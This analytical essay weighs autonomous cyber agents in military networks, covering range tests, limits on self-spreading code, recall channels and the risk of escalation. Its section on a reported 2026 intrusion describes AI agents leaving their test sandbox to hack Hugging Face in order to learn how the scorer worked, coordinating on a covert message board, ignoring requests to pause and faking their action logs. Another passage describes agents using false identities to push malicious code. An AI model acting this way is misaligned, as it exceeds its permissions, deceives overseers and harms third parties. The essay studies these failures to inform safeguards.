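Even if the figure is right, it measures only the amount of work. An agent that tries 900 useless passwords while a person makes 100 good decisions would be credited with 90% of the work. The number of successes is more informative. If "a handful" means five, the hackers broke into about one target in six, but Anthropic does not report how many they would have broken into without AI.

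Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports of a possible later case, in which suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services and gives no details, so the claim still needs to be confirmed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents have also attacked real targets without being told to, even in AISI's own tests.

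### From the range to a brigade's network

A tactical network differs from these ranges mainly in who monitors it, what runs on it, how much computing power it has, and whether an agent inside it can connect to anything outside.

Alert defenders would make the length of an attack much more important. If they have a chance *d* of noticing the agent in any hour, the chance that it finishes a job of *T* hours unnoticed is (1 − *d*) to the power *T*. Zero Energy supplies realistic values for *T*, while the two values for *d* here are invented:

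| Run on Zero Energy | Length in hours | Unnoticed if *d* = 5% | Unnoticed if *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 | 76% | 31% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | 45% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | 11% | less than 0.01% |

An agent that tried to be quiet would lower *d* but probably take longer. Nobody has published a test that measures this tradeoff. An attack that takes fifteen hours is too slow to use against a column that will reach a river in a few hours, but fast enough to use against a headquarters that stays in one place for two days.

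The machines on the ranges mostly run common office software, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. Military radios use message formats that rarely appear in public text, and some of these formats are secret. An agent could experiment with an unknown radio, as the Astra models did with unfamiliar problems on the range, but each experiment on a live network might raise an alarm or break the link it is using. The defending agent should have the advantage here because its makers can give it the manuals.

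Unfamiliar equipment is a problem for trained defenders too, because the simulators leave out most of the work. In CAGE 4, restoring a machine takes five steps. A real vehicle that had to fetch a clean 4-gigabyte copy over a radio link carrying 64 kilobits a second would need almost six days for the transfer alone. A copy stored on board would avoid the delay, but somebody would have to put it there and keep it current. King and colleagues acknowledge that turning the agents' simple actions into real ones needs more engineering. Dudman (2025) narrows another part of the gap between simulation and real networks in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, with a defender that chooses which machines to act on using only the alerts a real intrusion detector could supply.

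The two kinds of agent need very different amounts of computing power. The trained defenders are tiny by current standards, and a vehicle's processor could probably run one, but they fail when the attacker changes pace. Language models adapt much better, but the strongest run on large servers. Although AISI disabled internet access during the Zero Energy runs, the models presumably ran on such servers outside the simulated network and sent their commands in.

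GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the words and parts of words a model takes in and produces), at about 1,300 a second. A captured computer that could handle 100 tokens a second would need eight and a half days to get through the same total, and it would have to run a weaker model.

An army can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap lasts, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra within a year, although AISI cautions that its result does not predict this. Such a model would help a headquarters with its own servers but would be too large for the iPad in the Army's plan for ECHOTRIBBLE.

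The small language model in *Trident* is a partial exception. Its 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, take up about 3.5 gigabytes when compressed, which a good laptop can hold. But the model only had to choose among moves in a simulator, and on a real network it would also have to make each one work.

### Which claims hold up

The tests do not support the claim that an autonomous program would respond well to an enemy who adapts, though advocates can still argue that a program on board could act when nobody else can. For now, a vehicle's crew might be better off with hand-written rules that allow only a few safe actions. Such rules beat the learning agents in the CAGE 4 contest and are easier to check. A clever enemy could exploit fixed rules too, but the commander would know in advance what the rules could do.

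Advocates of autonomous attack have the stronger results, but these come from agents that had the support of a data centre and that nobody was looking for. The advocates' argument assumes an agent inside a headquarters that its owners cannot reach, and no public test has put an agent there with only the computers it finds. The tests are more relevant to an attack carried out over a working link long before a battle. A person could supervise that attack, which would remove much of the case for full autonomy.

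The sceptics' point about preparation has weakened most. Sandworm took about five months to get from the Ukrainian power companies' offices to their control systems. That isn't directly comparable with 15 hours on a small range, but the different conditions probably don't explain the whole gap. The sceptics' point about secrecy still stands, because nobody was looking for the intruder in any of AISI's runs. Their doubt about military effect also stands, because the models on Zero Energy won by gaining control of computers, and nobody has yet tested on a range whether such an attack would delay orders to an enemy company.

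For advocates of restraint, the findings Claude invented in 2025 matter at least as much as the successes. If an attacking agent falsely reported that it had disabled the enemy's command servers, its own commander might send a company across the river because of that report. Human hackers checked Claude's claims before relying on them. An agent working alone would have to check its own, and no published range result shows how often it would do so correctly.

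## Whether a released agent can be kept within bounds

An agent that judges its situation correctly can still go where its owners don't want it, or keep running after they want it to stop. Makers of self-spreading code have built in limits against this since the 1980s. In *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) surveyed 18 well-known programs from 1982 to 2012 to see which of their limits a military weapon could use. They distinguished passive limits, which the code applies on its own based on what it finds on a machine, from active limits, which depend on an outside command. They concluded that a careful maker can confine a weapon's effects to particular systems, but only as well as the intelligence about the target allows.

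### Limits inside the code

A program that checks for its intended target can leave other machines unharmed. A more detailed description of the target makes the program less likely to attack the wrong machine but more likely to miss the right one. Suppose each feature fits one machine in ten by chance. A description with three features would then fit about 1,000 machines in a million, and one with six would fit about one. But if each feature of the real target has a 5% chance of having changed since a spy recorded it, a program that requires all six to match will miss its target 26% of the time, compared with 14% for three. A mobile headquarters changes often, so its attackers would be tempted to use fewer features.

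A detailed description of the target can also reveal the weapon's purpose to the enemy. The makers of Gauss, a spying program from 2012, avoided this by encrypting part of it with a key that the program could derive only from the settings of the right computer. When Raymond and colleagues wrote, nobody had managed to decrypt it. The method also protects bystanders, because the encrypted part cannot run without the key.

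Limits on copying keep a program from clogging machines and networks. The simplest is to check whether a machine already has a copy. The Morris worm of 1988 did this, but its maker had it ignore the check one time in seven to make it harder to eradicate. A machine that the worm reached 71 times would have been running about 11 copies. Melissa, an email virus of 1999, sent itself to only 50 of each victim's contacts, but the outbreak could still grow, since 50 infections could lead to 2,500 and then to 125,000.

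A counter that each copy passes on to the next would limit the whole outbreak. If each copy may make three others and the line ends after five generations, there can be no more than 364 copies. If the counter fails, ten generations produce 88,573. An agent that builds a new version of itself for each device, as the US Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, might lose the counter in a rebuild. If one rebuild in 100 drops it, about 10% of the lines of descent have lost it after ten generations, and those lines keep growing after the others have stopped.

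An expiry date works without any link to the agent's owners and mainly protects against forgotten copies. But the date may come too late. Welchia was set to expire more than four months after it had clogged the US Navy's network, and Slammer took only ten minutes to reach almost every machine it could. An expiry date also relies on the host machine's clock, which an enemy can set forward to get rid of the agent or back to keep it running for study.

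If owners can recall an agent, they can act on what they learn after releasing it. The servers that directed Flame, another spying program of 2012, could send it a module that wiped it from an infected machine. The security firm Symantec reported that Flame's operators sent this module soon after researchers exposed them. It could reach only machines that still contacted a server the operators controlled.

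An agent can delete itself on command or after finishing its job, which makes its code harder for the enemy to study or reuse. If a backup contains a copy, restoring the machine can bring the agent back. Deletion may also destroy the evidence that the agent's owners need to find out what it did.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet carried an unusually precise description of its target and did damage only if it found one of two arrangements of Siemens industrial controllers. In one, the controller ran at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, made by either of two companies, one Iranian and one Finnish. In the other, a different controller ran six groups of 164 drives. Few places other than the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz would have matched either description. The worm did no deliberate harm to other computers, although their owners had to pay to remove it.

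Stuxnet's limits on spreading worked much less well. It was supposed to delete itself from a flash drive after three infections, and also to delete itself after 21 days. According to Raymond and colleagues, who cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, neither limit worked. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Stuxnet also had an expiry date of 24 June 2012, but researchers had found the worm two years earlier.

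Stuxnet is good evidence that a target check can protect bystanders, and equally that a limit may not work if nobody has tested it properly. It was also a favourable case, because its makers had years to study a plant in a fixed location. Its spread exposed the operation and gave everyone else a sophisticated weapon to examine.

NotPetya shows what happens without an effective target check. In June 2017 its makers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military hackers, put it into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. Almost all the first victims therefore did business in Ukraine. The worm then spread by itself from their computers through company networks, including to offices abroad, and made data unrecoverable. It hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at about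 $10 billion.

The hackers could have been more selective. The security firm ESET found that their access to the accounting program gave them the official registration number of each company that used it, which they could have used to draw up a list of targets. Even a crude check of keyboard settings might have helped. The first version of Conficker, in 2008, used one to spare computers with Ukrainian settings, and NotPetya could have used one to attack only those computers. Perhaps its makers misjudged how far it would spread, as Maschmeyer's account suggests, or perhaps they did not care. Raymond and colleagues concede that their framework is of little use to people who ignore the ethics of what they release.

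Limits on code that spreads and destroys as quickly as NotPetya help only if they take effect before the damage. NotPetya typically wrecked a machine within about an hour of arriving, so an expiry date a week later would have made little difference, and a recall order would have had to reach every copy within that hour.

### Recall or silence

An agent's makers set its passive limits before launch, when they know least about what it will encounter. To correct it later, they have to communicate with it, and each message may expose it. If every contact gave the enemy an independent 2% chance of finding the agent, the chance of discovery would reach about 50% after 35 contacts.

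| Agent contacts its owners | Longest wait for a recall order | Chance of staying hidden for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1 hour | 3% |
| Every six hours | 6 hours | 57% |
| Every day | 1 day | 87% |
| Every week | 1 week | 98% |

If two governments agree to a ceasefire, an agent that contacts its owners once a day might keep attacking for almost another day. One that contacts them every hour would stop much sooner, but its frequent messages would probably have led the enemy to it before the ceasefire. The owners also can't learn of an agent's mistakes while it is out of contact, so they may never think to recall it.

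An agent that listened for broadcast orders without answering would expose itself less. But its owners could not tell whether it had received an order, and no broadcast would reach it inside an air-gapped network.

Someone other than the owners can also use the channel. American investigators removed the spying program PlugX from thousands of computers by using its own self-delete command. A maker can guard against this by having the agent accept only orders with a valid digital signature. An enemy who stole the signing key could still take full control of the agents. If the agents accepted only an order to stop, the thief could end the operation but could not turn them against their owners. The owners, however, could not send them new targets.

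Raymond and colleagues describe a compromise called hybrid control, in which a program checks its surroundings and contacts its owners only if those surroundings meet certain conditions. Such an agent could search without contacting its owners, then ask permission once, just before doing damage. At 2% per contact, the added risk is small, and the owners could refuse if the target was wrong or the war had ended. This is probably the best arrangement where a link exists. On an air-gapped network the agent cannot ask, so its owners must choose between an agent that does no damage and one that needs no permission.

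### Feigned attacks

Defenders who automate their responses risk having the enemy trigger them. An enemy might get the defending software to cut the link between a headquarters and its artillery just by making friendly traffic look hostile, without putting any working malware into the network.

Feints work because an automatic response has a cost. Suppose that cutting the link costs a brigade two vehicles each time, while ignoring a real attack costs ten. Faced with one real attack, the software should cut the link and accept the loss of two vehicles. Now the enemy sends four feints along with the attack, and the software cannot tell the five alerts apart. If it cuts the link every time, the brigade loses ten vehicles. If it ignores them all, the real attack gets through and the brigade also loses ten. With *n* feints, a cost *c* for each response and a harm *h* from the attack, the smallest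 possible loss is

the lesser of (*n* + 1) × *c* and *h*.

Four easy feints have therefore removed the whole benefit of the automatic defence. The enemy may need only one if he times it well, since a false alarm that isolates a headquarters for ten minutes during a river crossing could help him more than a real intrusion the week before.

Better detection is the most direct remedy. The software could also wait for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, which the enemy would have to deceive too, but waiting gives a real attack more time. Its owners could limit how many links it may cut without approval, make each cut expire after a few minutes, and forbid it to cut the last link to any unit. An enemy who knew about that final rule would try to attack over the protected link. A commander might accept that risk, because a link carrying some hostile traffic can still carry orders.

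These are mostly arguments about what an enemy could do. The French navy disconnected its own network in 2009 to stop Conficker, which shows how disruptive a defensive measure can be, but nobody had tricked the navy into it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike older malware, an agent built on a capable language model can look for ways around its limits when they block its task. The fullest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

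OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, on an isolated virtual computer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that for 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer. Many of these tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

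METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents turned a shared service for installing software into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

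The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer by cheating, but predicted that the scorer would reject it because they had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had used it, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

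The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped for this reason, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. In a military swarm, a captured or mistaken agent might start an attack in the same way if the others did not check who could give orders.

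Agents also ignored requests from other agents to pause. The agents that sent the requests had no authority either, so this did not test whether a released agent can be recalled. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

METR found falsified records of actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. An army that wants to check an agent afterwards therefore needs a record that the agent cannot alter. The Army's Project Griffin is required to log its own actions automatically, but the log is of little use unless somebody protects it from tampering.

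People could have stopped the runs earlier. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. The agents' activity brought down the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, resumed testing on 7 July and did not detect the renewed activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. A faster off switch would not have shortened the delay, because people had an alert but did not see what it meant.

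OpenAI had left many of its usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software controls. Even that may not be enough for a large force of agents. If, for example, the controls cut the share of agents that misbehave from 5% to 0.05%, there would still be a 39% chance that at least one agent in a force of 1,000 misbehaved.

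OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safe, and outsiders have not confirmed the figure. METR's team had six days and far more text than people could read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. The team found several errors in the model's work and expects that it missed others. The main counts seem reliable, but the accounts of individual agents' motives are less certain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

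### Unrequested attacks in other tests

AISI had a smaller incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a task on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But AISI warned that several attempts failed only because people were alert.

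Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These are poor estimates of how often each model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-bounds actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The five other models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs, but a behavior that occurs once in 50 runs could easily fail to appear in 44.

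As Scientific American points out, the agents did not break out of anything, since AISI had given them internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

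AISI notes that Anthropic had also reported incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The July cases were therefore not isolated, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs went well.

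### From AI companies to armies

Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has called the incidents at AI companies worth studying, ExecutiveGov reports. About 600 organisations connect to the classified network that American intelligence agencies share. Mathew wants clear limits on what autonomous systems may do there, because one system's actions could affect all the others. The comparison holds in at least one respect, since OpenAI's agents met through an ordinary service that many isolated computers shared, and military networks have such services too.

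The missing safeguards make the tests less relevant to some military agents than to others. A defending agent could keep a filter that blocks hacking, but the same filter would stop an attacking agent from doing its job, so a test without it is closer to the attacking agent's real conditions. But the hundredfold improvement that OpenAI measured came from instructions and surrounding software, and an attacking agent could carry versions of both. It is unknown how well they would work on a computer that the enemy controls.

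OpenAI's other main remedy is to monitor the agents' written reasoning. It believes that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This could work for defending agents, whose owners control the machines and can read everything the agents write. But an agent hiding in an enemy's network cannot send out long records of its reasoning without drawing attention. It could carry a small monitoring program, but the two would compete for computing power, and the enemy could tamper with both.

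Impossible tasks are a danger for armies as well. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. An agent ordered to disable a command server that staff have already taken away is in much the same position. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when they cannot complete a task. A commander can also limit how long the agent searches and state in its orders that finding nothing is an acceptable result.

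Other causes apply mainly to the tests. An agent in the field has no scorer to deceive, and few armies would launch tens of thousands of agents at once with a shared place to leave messages. OpenAI also says that the agents behind the intrusion used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, which an agent running a small model on a captured laptop could not do. Such an agent would be less able to get round its limits, but also less able to recognise a hospital's computer.

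After the intrusion, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the agents' activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An army could use the same rule for defensive agents on its own network, where the order to pause would normally reach them. But in war, an enemy who knew about the rule could try to trigger such an alert just before an attack, so that the army's staff would pause their own agents.

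## Whether automated cyber fighting could widen a war

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that could repair its servers and publish what had happened. If an American military software agent broke into a Chinese or Russian command network in the same way, the Chinese or Russian government would have to decide whether anyone in Washington had ordered it. A wrong decision could bring new countries into a war, or weapons that neither side had used before.

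Tyugu feared that agents might combine and start a conflict by themselves. Software can also widen a war in more ordinary ways. It can retaliate against the wrong country, accidentally enter a system that serves nuclear forces, or leave a commander with so little information that he assumes the worst.

### Hitting back at the wrong country

Suppose hackers in one country take over a server in a neutral country and use it to attack a third. The victim's software traces the traffic only as far as the server. The software is authorised to retaliate, so within seconds it disables the server and the machines around it. Officials in the neutral country see only that a foreign military has attacked them. If their own software also retaliates, a second exchange begins before anyone has looked for the real hackers.

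In 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine that the agency was working on software called MonsterMind, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. He said the software would look for traffic patterns typical of a foreign attack and could fire back without human involvement. He imagined someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, so that the United States ended up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

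The evidence for MonsterMind is thin. Snowden learned of it during a briefing about an NSA data centre in Utah, according to The Moscow Times' *Snowden US Cyber Warfare Program Could Provoke War With Russia* (2014). Engadget's *Snowden* (2014) notes that he knew little beyond the outline and had fled the United States more than a year earlier. The NSA declined to discuss the details. The claim that the agency was planning automatic retaliation comes from one witness, and nothing public shows that the agency ever retaliated automatically.

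The danger he described does not depend on whether MonsterMind existed. If a system identified the source of an attack correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have a 64% chance of replying to the wrong party at least once in 20 replies. An enemy could make such mistakes more common by faking attacks that appear to come from someone else. Better tracing would help, but it has limits. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction on a network was impractical and probably unconstitutional.

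People also misjudge who is behind a cyberattack. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes a case from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, said the government "assumed" that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Software acting on the same assumption could have struck Iraq before anyone identified the hackers.

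### Straying into nuclear systems

Entanglement is the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten command, communication and warning systems that serve both. The United States has several such systems, and China and Russia may have them too, but they disclose less. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has missiles or aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, so the forces may overlap even where their networks are separate.

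Suppose an army releases an agent to disrupt the network that directs an enemy's conventional missiles. The agent follows an unmapped connection to a relay that also carries orders to nuclear forces. The defenders discover it there but cannot quickly tell whether it is copying data or preparing to cut the link, or whether its owners meant it to reach the relay. If they fear losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike, they may disperse their mobile launchers or threaten to use the weapons. If the launchers move, the army that released the agent has to guess why.

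A country that is confident its weapons would survive can also misread such an intrusion. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton's example of American early-warning satellites, which detect nuclear missiles but also help defend Europe against conventional ones. Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, and Washington might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. An agent in the satellites' ground network could give the same impression. When Acton wrote in 2020, American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

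An agent could widen a war without doing any damage, because defenders may mistake spying for an attack. Spying can also cause damage by accident. Snowden said that the NSA tried to hack a major Syrian internet router in 2012 and disabled it by mistake, temporarily crippling internet access in the country.

Acton was writing about malware that spreads further than its makers intended. An agent that explores is more likely to reach a nuclear system by an unknown route, because it is designed to find routes. Its owners could instruct it to turn back from anything nuclear, but a shared relay carries mostly ordinary traffic and probably has no label the agent could recognise.

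Experts disagree about how vulnerable nuclear command is to cyber attack. Acton cites three Russian specialists who thought their country's strategic command systems were probably safe because they are isolated. Another specialist he cites called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear forces fanciful, and expects a cyber attack to cause a delay at best. But a government may act on its fear of such an attack even if the attack would have failed.

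### When the commander loses the picture

If a commander's screens go blank or show reports that make no sense, he may be unable to tell whether equipment has failed, the enemy is jamming him or a larger attack has begun. He could lose his forces if he waits and an attack is coming, so he might fire on aircraft that he would otherwise have watched. The other side, which may have done nothing, could then fire back. A defending agent could start this sequence without any enemy action by cutting off a headquarters in response to a false alarm.

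Acton gives two reasons why fear of cyber attack makes such a mistake more likely. A false warning of a missile attack ends when no missiles arrive, but a skilful cyber attack might leave no signs, so finding none does not reassure anyone. Operators may also be tempted to blame a failure on hackers rather than take the blame themselves.

The danger is greatest if the commander has nuclear weapons and permission to use them when he loses contact with his leaders, which is called predelegation. Acton mentions Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who interviewed officers during the Cold War and found that they tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. The United States no longer predelegates authority to launch, and blackouts are much less likely than they were. Acton worries that fear of cyber attack could lead states to adopt predelegation.

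### Why it has rarely happened

Rival states have attacked each other's networks for decades with little serious escalation, as Just Security acknowledges. No government answered NotPetya with force, and the hackers in Kostyuk and Zhukov's study of the Donbas did not even respond to each other's attacks.

According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, several features of cyber operations affect escalation. These operations usually destroy less than conventional attacks, so a victim can absorb them more easily. Identifying who is responsible also takes time, which makes a quick reply difficult.

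Surveys suggest that people are reluctant to retaliate in kind. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes an experiment in which 800 online respondents chose how to react to a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% preferred escalatory offensive options. In related games, players acting as leaders in Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. The respondents faced no real consequences, so their answers are weak evidence of what leaders would do under attack.

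In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das tested how the type of attack and the identification of the attacker affect public support for retaliation in the United States. Agreement between the two main parties about who was responsible consistently affected that support. Politicians need time to reach such agreement, and software that retaliates within seconds would act before they could.

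### A wargame with 115 cabinets

The most detailed evidence on nuclear escalation comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer divided 580 players into 115 teams. Many players had government, military or industry experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes it over. In the second, which some groups did not play, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

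The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber attack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had the same kind of attack against them. Both conditions applied to the third group, and neither applied to the fourth.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyber attack, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
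|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber attack and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second, which is at most ten teams. But if half of all teams had the cyber attack, and nine teams had used nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to it, the chance that all nine would be in that half is only about one in 500.

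Teams that knew only of their own weakness became more cautious, which counts against the simplest version of the fear behind entanglement, that a government unsure of its nuclear command will strike before it loses the ability. Confidence in the cyber attack was more dangerous, as nineteen teams planned to combine it with other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, such as air strikes or special forces raids. Just over 30% of the teams that had no such cyber attack still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

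Some teams did respond to weakness by automating the launch of nuclear weapons or delegating the launch decision. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the nuclear command system. Under that order, an agent that strayed into the system could start a nuclear war without any decision by the national leaders.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber attack more powerful than a real one would probably be. The teams also had no live opponent, so the game could not test whether responses would escalate from one round to the next. No published wargame from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this with AI cyber agents on both sides.

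### Would restraint last without people?

Just Security attributes cyber operations' good record on escalation partly to human operators, who could pause, redirect or abort an attack. It does not expect agents to change states' basic reasons for caution, but it expects more frequent attacks on military systems, with failures of less familiar kinds. The higher frequency alone could lead to more crises. If one operation in 10,000 led to a serious crisis, 100 operations a year would cause one crisis a century on average, and 10,000 would cause one a year.

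Speed has a different effect. Let each reply do *k* times as much damage as the attack it answers. After *n* replies, the damage is

*kⁿ*

times that of the first attack. Suppose each side's software overestimates the damage it has suffered by 10% and then adds 10% to deter the enemy. Then *k* is about 1.2. The damage doubles after four replies and has grown more than a hundredfold after 26. If people decide on one reply a week, that takes half a year, and leaders have a month to notice the first doubling. If software replies every ten seconds, it takes a little over four minutes.

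An exchange grows only if *k* is greater than one. If *k* is 0.8, the exchange dies out, and it does so sooner at machine speed. Speed matters because it prevents people from lowering *k* once they see that the exchange is growing. Each side's programmers would have to set *k* to a safe level in advance, without knowing the other side's rules.

Some causes of restraint would survive automation. Most cyber attacks would still destroy less than bombs, and governments could still prefer to absorb them. But the time it takes to identify an attacker would no longer delay a response if the software did not wait. Colleagues would also lose their chance to object, because an agent has no cabinet that can overrule it. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, by contrast, one player reported that the team had removed him or her as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

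Others are more alarmed. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, warn of "flash wars" too fast for human oversight. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* predicts that the time for diplomacy will shrink from hours to milliseconds. Neither offers evidence that exchanges between agents would escalate this way. Somebody would also have to order aircraft to take off before fighting between networks turned into bombing, and that person would have time to think unless the government had automated or delegated the order. The good record therefore probably depends more on human decisions at that point than on human decisions at each step of the hacking.

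### Keeping agents away from nuclear command

Just Security calls on states to pledge not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes similar proposals from September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would allow only people to start AI-enabled attacks on these nuclear systems or on important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command, and wants the United States and China to agree on what human control means. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that principle does not cover cyber attacks on the systems that carry those decisions.

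Acton's broader proposal would prohibit all cyber operations, including spying, against another state's nuclear forces and their command systems. Inspectors could not verify such a promise, but a state that broke it would risk being discovered and targeted in the same way. As a first step, Acton suggests governments assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve such an operation.

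Any of these promises could prevent a deliberate attack, but an accidental one by a stray agent is harder to prevent. The agent could avoid shared relays only if it had a list of them, and no government is likely to give its enemies one. Its owners could keep it out of every military network that might have a nuclear connection, but that would rule out many of the command networks they built it to attack. In the wargame's second scenario, more than 80% of the teams that had the cyber attack used it, which suggests that leaders would also find the promise hard to keep.

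States can also reduce the danger on their own. Schneider and colleagues recommend nuclear command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker is less confident of success. Backup links would make a commander less likely to mistake one failed connection for the start of a war.

### Waiting before hitting back

Software can block hostile traffic at the edge of its own network without identifying the sender, but it must identify the sender before it retaliates. An army can therefore let agents act at machine speed inside its own network and require a delay, or a person's approval, before they do anything outside it. All the actions the US Army has listed for Project Griffin are inside its own network.

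With a one-hour delay before each reply, the 26 replies would take more than a day instead of four minutes, and someone could stop the exchange after the first. But if the attack comes from a server abroad and blocking does not work, the damage continues for that hour. The delay still seems worthwhile in most cases, since striking back at one server rarely stops an attacker who has others. In an open war with a known enemy, a commander may reasonably want a shorter delay, but the risk of hitting a neutral country remains.

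A delay does little to help a commander who no longer knows what is happening. He needs a backup source of information, and orders to wait if he does not have one.

### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that there was no formal AI agreement at the summit.

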